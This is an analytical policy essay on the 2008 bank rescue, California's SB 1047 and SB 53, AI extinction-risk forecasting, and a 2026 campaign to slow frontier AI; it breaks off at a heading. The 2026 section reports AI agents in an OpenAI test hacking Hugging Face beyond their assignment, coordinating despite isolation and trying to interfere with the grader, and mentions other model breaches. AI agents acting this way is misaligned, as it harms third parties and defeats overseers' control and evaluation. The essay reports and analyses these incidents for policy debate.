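Bargaining before the House vote seems to have done fairly little harm. The S&P 500 fell about 3% between 19 and 26 September, while negotiators added most of the safeguards. The Treasury had already guaranteed money market funds on 19 September without waiting for Congress, which helped contain the run on them. Washington Mutual, a large savings bank, failed on 25 September, and nobody can say whether passing the Act sooner would have saved it.

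The rejection did more visible damage and achieved much less, but share prices recovered more than half of that day's loss the next day. They fell much further after the Act passed. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the index closed at 996 on 7 October, four days after Bush signed the Act. That was about 10% below its close on the day of the rejection. The fall on 29 September therefore can't be treated as damage caused by delay, because passing the bill didn't stop the panic.

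An earlier Act might not have brought help much sooner either. Under the original plan, the first auction would probably have taken place in early December and been small. The Treasury turned to injecting capital into banks only as markets worsened in October, but it might have done so sooner if it had held the money in September. Thirteen days passed between the draft and the Act, so the delay can't have held up the capital by much more than that. The value of those days depends on whether they would have saved a particular bank or stopped a run, and there is no comparable case to test this against.

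The warning itself may have done some harm. The economist John Taylor noted that the strain in lending between banks grew much more after officials announced the rescue than it had immediately after Lehman failed. He blamed the government's unpredictable response. The timing doesn't prove him right, since losses from Lehman were still spreading. But Swagel, who helped design the rescue, also thinks that the way officials proposed it, and the sight of Congress struggling to respond, must have led people to cut their spending. Unlike a physicist's warning about black holes, a warning that banks are about to fail can make the failure more likely, because people who hear it may withdraw their money.

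## California's SB 1047 and the argument over AI risk estimates

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) from causing catastrophes, though no AI system had yet caused one. Congress had debated the bank rescue during a crisis, but California's legislators weren't facing one. They had to rely on accounts of how a disaster might happen, and on experts whose estimates of the risk of the worst outcome differed by a factor of 100 or more.

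### What the bill required

The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million retraining. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included:

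- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other grave harms of comparable severity

A harm didn't count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

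Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down quickly. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to the public, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

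The fear that AI would help people make weapons rested on a fairly clear mechanism, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes from the AI policy writer Holden Karnofsky. Few people who want to make a biological weapon know how, and few who know how want to, but an AI system that could replace an expert adviser would supply the missing skill. The available evidence was mildly reassuring. In a RAND exercise published in 2024, which the paper cites, researchers playing terrorists planned a biological attack, and having a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. But that result concerned the models of the time, and the bill's supporters were worried about later ones.

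### Why the governor vetoed it

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, who owned an AI company. After legislators amended it, the AI company Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Google and Meta opposed it, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, reported staunch resistance from many others in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI. Some Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), Representative Zoe Lofgren and several colleagues told the governor that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

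The pattern of support for the bill doesn't closely match Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers," who back regulations they profit from. The bill put its heaviest duties on companies that could spend $100 million on a single model, and most of them fought it, while smaller rivals were exempt. A critic could still suspect Anthropic of self-interest, because it already had a safety policy and would have had to change less than some competitors.

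Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected some opponents' claim that there was no problem to solve and wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it imposed strict standards on a large model even if people used it only for basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how their abilities were developing.

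Newsom's point about smaller models is good. The bill would have let a state agency change the 10²⁶ threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have changed only with inflation. If a cheap model had turned out to be dangerous, officials would have needed a new law to cover it. That is a reason to add a second test, but not to leave expensive models uncovered too. Newsom's complaint about basic tasks is weaker, because the bill addressed the danger that someone might use a general-purpose model for something else.

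### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had opposed SB 1047 and co-founded an AI company. The group recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first safety law for the most advanced AI.

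| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has the heaviest duties** | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| **Safety plan** | Must show how the developer will take reasonable care | The developer publishes its own plan and must follow it |
| **Release of a risky model** | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but the developer must publish a report first |
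| **Outside checks** | Yearly independent audit | The developer says how far outsiders took part in its tests |
| **Reporting an incident** | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

In its analysis of an earlier draft, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 a "light-touch approach" because it sets no particular standard for the plans and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. This makes the law easy to follow, and a developer could comply fully with a poor plan. But according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary, every three months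 or on another reasonable schedule, of the risks from using their models internally.

Under the revenue test, a start-up with billions from investors but little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and still avoid the heaviest duties, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315.

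### Can anyone estimate the risk of extinction?

SB 1047 did not mention human extinction, but the subject came up in much of the debate over the bill. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments should ignore all estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for estimates of extinction risk from AI.

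Forecasters can sometimes base an estimate on similar past events, as car insurers do when they set premiums, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. People have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these are no help in estimating whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also work from a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate how rare large ones must be, even though nobody has seen an asteroid destroy civilisation. Asteroids follow well-understood physics, whereas the danger from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

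The remaining basis for estimating AI risk is personal judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) tried to persuade one another. It ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its estimates are now historical.

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
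|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had a financial incentive to change each other's minds, but few minds changed. The way the question was asked also greatly affected the answers. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, reports that the institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of extinction by AI as a percentage, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers told people from the same sample that the chance of dying by lightning was one in 300,000 and asked them to give the chance of extinction by AI as "1 in X". The median answer was one in 30 million, lower by a factor of 600,000.

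### The two forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' track records can't show which of these widely differing estimates to trust. Suppose forecaster F always gives the exact probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% even when the true chance is one in a million. F is more accurate, but their forecasts differ only when the true probability is below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about 100 million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

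These figures depend on F and G answering different questions, which lets luck hide the small gap between them. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 140,000 forecasts would be enough under the first scoring rule. If all the questions were about events with a true chance between 0 and 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. A habit of overstating rare dangers can therefore be detected in fields with many rare dangers to forecast, such as insurance, but not in forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can score even once. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about extinction, which is the case they care about.

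They also suspect the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages cautious forecasters to give higher estimates. In a footnote, they admit that other biases might lower the estimates, but they leave those aside because they think people who want to restrict freedom should have to justify their numbers.

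Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than estimates of AI risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record on such forecasts has some value. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced results at that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters were therefore off by ten years and the experts by five, although Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' risk estimates more if they had to choose. These errors are a reason to doubt confident claims that dangerous abilities are far away. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, because a system that arrives early may still be controllable.

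### Regulating without an exact number

The law professor Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments have never needed exact probabilities to regulate. They have made rules about climate change, pandemics and genetically modified organisms while experts could only estimate the dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would rule out a great many existing laws. He is right, since reasonable people reject the reasoning behind many ordinary taxes and safety rules.

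He also thinks forecasters can break the risk of extinction into parts that have precedents. They can estimate the chances that someone builds an AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that the conflict ends in extinction, and then multiply the three. For the first, AI systems already surpass people at chess. For the second, an AI system that had to sort data, and do it quickly, deleted the data instead. For the third, humans and invasive animals have driven many less capable species to extinction.

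Breaking up the problem shows where people disagree, but it doesn't produce a reliable total. If reasonable estimates for each of the three parts run from 10% to 90%, their product can be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. The parts may also be linked. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the Republican primaries, which put his chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. Trump won, probably in part because a candidate strong enough to survive one stage was likely to survive the next.

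Tokson relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. He appears to mean the AI Impacts survey published in January 2024, in which the share ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the wording, and only one version of the question produced a majority. He then recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but a ban on advanced AI could also have a terrible worst outcome if AI would have stopped some other disaster.

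People who organise forecasting make a more modest case for it, arguing that a number is clearer than a phrase such as "very unlikely" and that changes in a group's estimate can be informative even if the estimate itself is doubtful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters can also say what event would change their estimate and by how much, which would help officials decide what to monitor.

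That is a fair defence of forecasting in general, but the Ukraine question was settled within weeks, and forecasters who answer many such questions learn from their mistakes. Numbers can also be unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would call someone an optimist only if that person's estimate were about a thousand times lower.

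### Do bad estimates favour doing nothing?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. They think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The objection is sound, because evidence too poor to show that restrictions would help is normally also too poor to show that they would hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for leaving developers free comes from a principle about who bears the burden of proof. Someone who puts that burden on developers could use the same poor estimates to demand a ban.

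Ignorance doesn't support a high estimate either. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years below 5%. Scientists put it at about one in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

How much the disagreement matters depends on how burdensome the measure is. In the earlier example of a government choosing whether to permit, stage or ban a technology, permitting it was best if the chance of harm was below about 2.1%. That government would permit the technology under the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and allow only limited, supervised use under the experts' median of 3%, but it would not ban the technology under either estimate.

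The case for a cheap measure is less sensitive to the choice of risk estimate. Suppose a reporting law costs developers $50 million a year and officials value a life at $1 million, far less than US regulators normally do. The death of everyone on Earth would be a loss of about $8 quadrillion, so the law would be worth its cost if it cut the yearly chance of extinction by at least one in 160 million. The superforecasters' median amounts to a chance of roughly one in 20,000 a year, so the law would only have to remove about one part in 8,000 of that risk. If the college graduates' figure of one in 30 million by 2100 is right, however, the law would not be worth its cost even if it eliminated the risk.

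Anyone could use this calculation to justify almost any cheap rule by claiming that it might slightly reduce the chance of extinction, which is a form of Pascal's mugging. The surveys contain estimates of the total risk, but officials need to know how much a particular law would reduce it. It is also unclear whether the forecasters assumed that governments would pass such laws. Supporters of a reporting law therefore have a stronger case if they show that it would also help with smaller harms, such as cyberattacks. Narayanan and Kapoor set nearly the same test when they ask for policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

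### When asking for evidence delays it

Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence but point out that AI companies hold much of it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but, to the dismay of many researchers, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet. Casper and colleagues quote advice to businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help an opponent in court. If governments wait for evidence before requiring companies to record and disclose dangers, that evidence may never appear.

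They therefore separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. A ban on an ingredient is a "what" rule, and a nutrition label is a "how" rule. Poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce the label sooner, because the label provides information. They list 15 "how" measures, including registration of large models, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

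This distinction explains much of what happened in California. SB 1047 consisted mostly of rules about how developers should work, but it also forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and officials would have had to apply that test with very little evidence. SB 53 dropped the prohibition and kept the reports. The case for evidence doesn't explain why it also dropped the yearly audits, since independent audits are on the list of 15.

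Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence to the tactics of tobacco companies, which disputed a harm that doctors could already measure in their patients. Critics of SB 1047 were asking about harms that nobody had observed. Casper and colleagues do show that five of the 17 people who signed a prominent appeal for evidence-based AI policy, including Fei-Fei Li, had business interests that the appeal did not disclose, which is a good reason to read it carefully. They also call the burden of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without estimating it. They are probably right about companies that spend $100 million on a model, but the burden would grow if legislators lowered the threshold. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security also applies, because a long safety report can reassure people without reducing the risk.

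People who disagree widely about the danger could still agree on rules that produce evidence, as long as the evidence comes before the harm and officials can act on it.

### A die with three hidden faces

Part of the disagreement over numbers may come from asking for the wrong kind of number. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with three faces hidden. One of the three visible faces has a star and the other two are blank. Three sensible questions about rolling a star have different answers:

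- How strong is the evidence for a star? One face in six certainly has one, so the "belief" is 1/6.
- How far could a star be possible? Two faces are certainly blank and the other four might have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6.
- What is the best single estimate? One in three of the visible faces has a star, so the probability is 1/3.

The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, measures ignorance. If someone revealed the hidden faces, the gap would close and all three answers would be the same.

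An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, with one share for the evidence that it will happen, one for the evidence that it won't, and one for what the expert doesn't know. The probability is the share for, divided by the shares for and against together. Lohn shows that two experts who both say 25% may mean almost opposite things:

| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
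|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well-informed expert** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Nearly ignorant expert** | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

In the earlier example, the well-informed expert's estimate of 25% gives the government a reason to allow the technology only in stages. The nearly ignorant expert's range, from 0.1% to 99.7%, includes figures that would justify permitting the technology, staging it or banning it, so this expert's 25% should carry very little weight.

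The method can also show where people disagree. In one study, a group worried about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could in theory have the same belief, 0.05%. The sceptics would then be claiming strong evidence against extinction, and the worried group would be claiming to know very little either way. Nobody asked the participants the extra questions that would show whether this was so.

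Lohn admits that combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two independent experts give 15% and 20% as their confidence in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 32%, because each has some evidence for the catastrophe and neither has any against it. If those remainders represent evidence against it, one standard formula gives 4% and another gives 3%. An analyst who guesses which the experts meant could therefore change the result about tenfold.

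People could also misuse plausibility. Any claim that nobody has investigated has a plausibility close to 100%, even the claim that dropping a pencil will end the world. A government that acted on plausibility alone would be following the strong form of the precautionary principle, while acting on belief alone would mean waiting for proof. Lohn notes that high plausibility figures might lead to more aggressive policy. Before acting on such figures, officials should ask what they could learn about the hidden faces.

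### Writing the disaster down first

Nobody can say how many ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Carpenter and colleagues want governments or other bodies to deliberately expand the list of known possibilities. One team would write a detailed story of a disaster. A separate group with experience in insurance would then estimate its probability and the losses it would cause. The organisers would publish the story with the estimates, and the teams would start again with a new story.

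US insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive material from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the time and wind direction specified. Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version, in which a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. When a scenario lists each step, readers can judge which is least likely and where someone could interrupt the sequence. The exercise may also calm people if a frightening idea turns out to need several implausible steps.

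The Atlanta exercise is a better precedent for estimating losses than for estimating probabilities. Insurers can count the buildings and workers near a street corner, and the government did not ask them how likely the bomb was. An underwriter estimating the probability of the subway attack would have the problem Narayanan and Kapoor describe, a lack of past cases. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a story feel more likely even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers independent of the underwriters, which should at least prevent the people who invented a disaster from deciding how probable it is.

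California could try the method without a new agency. Large developers already send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, but each company chooses its own scenarios and methods, which makes the summaries hard to compare. If the state invited every company to assess the same written scenario, officials could see where the answers differed and ask why.

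## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI

Supporters of SB 1047 warned in 2024 about harms that no AI system had yet caused. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by themselves. During the test, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although nobody had instructed them to attack it.

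METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. Nobody was hurt, and the breach did little economic damage.

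### From the breach to the midterm elections

On 28 July, about two weeks after the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The frontier means the most advanced AI models. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signatories, and the programmer Simon Willison later put their number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" and wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

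According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording that people signed. The signatures therefore don't represent 1,324 separate judgements.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". Days later, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Hugging Face breach had also convinced him that more capable agents with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage.

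Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside each leading company, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow.

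President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a federal law.

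### What people have now seen AI do

The breach confirmed several fears about AI agents. They attacked a target outside their assignment, hundreds of them worked together without permission, and they tried to interfere with the system that was grading them. There were other incidents. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, cite a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months earlier. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

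E.J. Antoni and Peter St. Onge, economists at the conservative Heritage Foundation, argue in Townhall that a security test exposed a security failure, as such tests are meant to, and that when a crash-test dummy goes through the windscreen, engineers redesign the restraints instead of outlawing cars. They are right that a failed test is first of all a reason to fix the fault. But car makers run crash tests on their own premises, and OpenAI's test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. By OpenAI's own account, it did not work out that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

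Amodei's larger fear, still a forecast, is that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a similar swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The warning is fairly precise because it includes a mechanism, an amount of damage and a period that ends in September 2027. However, he predicts only that such a swarm could do this. If no botnet appears by then, he may have been wrong, or companies may have kept dangerous agents contained. Tests on an isolated copy of a large network would be a better check than waiting.

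Recursive self-improvement is partly real. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. But Amodei says no current AI can build its successor without people.

Human extinction is as speculative as it was before the breach. To cause it, AI systems would have to keep control of enough computers and equipment while everyone tried to stop them, find a way to kill people everywhere, and have some goal that led them to do it. The breach is evidence about disobedience and coordination, but very little of it bears on these further steps. Agents might well misbehave in a hacking test whether or not AI will ever threaten humanity, so their misbehavior should change an estimate of the risk of extinction only modestly.

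Wimbish and Dayen report that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, puts the chance that AI could cause extinction at more than 10%. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Amodei has given a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction. Both figures are personal judgements and have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

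### Four bargains on offer

Embedded evaluators would check whether a company trains and protects its models as it claims to, and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give them the kind of access employees have. The AI blogger thezvi welcomes the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but complains that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect trade secrets.

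The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to control how their models behave, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no auditor, so a company can choose a lenient auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord leaves room for stricter rules later, as the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

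The main bill for mandatory standards is the FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

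Amodei's November plan is stricter. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) ("Anthropic's chief proposes limits on model training") reports that government agencies or licensed testers would examine the most advanced models. If a model's abilities passed certain limits before its safeguards caught up, the authorities could block its training or use. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

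Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei does not explain who would watch the regulator. The objection is reasonable for any official who can stop one company's work and leave a rival's alone. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and allowing appeals to a court would address much of this concern. thezvi also worries that a company could satisfy the rules only on paper. Anthropic already has a safety document it wrote for California's SB 53 and a separate policy of its own.

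The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the House version covers AI systems that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, though officials would adjust the figure every year. Nobody could train or modify a covered system, or deploy one not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The bill would also ban superintelligence. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

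| | Who pays | Who gains | What would lift it | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | The companies, in staff time and the risk of leaked secrets | The public, which gets independent information, and companies that want to be trusted | Nobody has said | No, but while it is voluntary a company can withdraw |
| **White House accord** | The companies, modestly | Signatories, if it spares them a stricter law, and the public, if the audits are honest | Nothing stated | No, but any signatory can leave |
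| **Mandatory standards** | Developers of advanced models, and users who wait longer for them | The public, and large firms if smaller ones can't afford to comply | In Amodei's plan, better safeguards | Each waiting period ends after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends it |
| **Superintelligence ban** | US developers, and people whom later models would have helped | The public if the danger is real, foreign rivals, and firms below the threshold | The pause ends once the department has staff and rules. Nothing stated would lift the ban | The pause has no end date, and the ban is permanent |

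Only Amodei's plan is a staged constraint, because it ties the limits to how well safeguards are keeping up, though somebody would still have to define the thresholds. The length of the pause in the ban bill depends on hiring and rule-making rather than on evidence about AI. Europe's moratorium on GM crops was similar, in that it ended when new legislation arrived. A president who disliked the pause could shorten it by staffing the department quickly and writing weak rules, and a Congress that liked it could prolong it by withholding the money for staff.

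The bill might also stop useful research. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with AI. Researchers often retrain a model to see whether they can correct a fault, and a rule against modifying covered systems would seem to prevent this unless it made an exception for safety work.

The definition of superintelligence also needs care. Crowell & Moring's list of criteria includes the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without permission. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the ban might cover some existing systems, including the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

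### Does fear serve the leading companies?

Critics on the right and the left suspect that AI companies benefit from raising alarm. They make at least four accusations, each of which needs different evidence.

Antoni and St. Onge think the companies want to shut out rivals. Audits and licences have fixed costs that a large company can absorb but "three guys in a garage" cannot. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman who accepts that AI could be dangerous, makes the same point about embedded evaluators. He is also suspicious of how quickly Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei, since they are his fiercest competitors.

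Three people in a garage are a poor example, because without much money they could not train a model large enough for these rules to cover. The charge is more plausible for medium-sized developers. In August, the leading companies and the White House agreed on a voluntary system for government review of new models, but the government did not publish the rules. Even if the people who wrote the rules were sincere, a small company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

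Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left, describe the planned cooperation between companies as a cartel. Competition law normally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, since they could use such an agreement to keep prices high. That danger exists even if the companies' safety fears are entirely justified, which is a reason for public officials to set any limits on the pace of development rather than leaving companies to agree on them privately.

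Other details fit the accusation less well. Antoni and St. Onge say the companies want taxpayers to shield them from liability. But in passages thezvi quotes from the November essay, Amodei says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws. Willison notes that Anthropic denies ever asking for a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's business whether or not it made anyone safer.

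Kinzinger also argues that frightening predictions raise valuations, because investors conclude that the technology is too powerful to miss. He is referring to Altman's warnings about jobs, but Anthropic's timing raises the same suspicion. The company went public in November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced a delay in training its next model. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of anyone's motives, but it does suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to cost Anthropic much.

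Wimbish and Dayen suspect nearly the opposite, that the companies are spending more than they can afford and want a safety pause so they can cut back without admitting it. Altman's decision not to seek a stock-market listing in 2026, "given everything happening with safety", could support this theory, since a company with weak accounts might prefer not to publish them. The same decision counts against the theory that he is using fear to raise his company's valuation. Cancelled orders for chips and data centres would be stronger evidence of weak finances. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts, so outsiders will be able to check the claim for at least one company.

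The last accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more research into a known harm. AI executives point to enormous future dangers instead, and politicians pay less attention to discrimination and deepfakes. He notes that in 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules, then later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law.

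That sequence of events does not show that one caused the other, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the executives planned it together. He was also writing in April, before the Hugging Face breach, which was a present harm. The warnings of 2026 don't seem to have crowded out other concerns in Congress. Crowell & Moring expect the new majority to work on data centres, workers' welfare and civil rights as well as the safety of frontier models.

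The critics also disagree about what the companies want. Kayser-Bril says the companies use fear to avoid regulation, while Antoni and St. Onge say they use it to obtain regulation. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would serve both purposes. The original FRONTIER Act is more open to these suspicions than Amodei's plan because it would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years.

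### What the companies gave up

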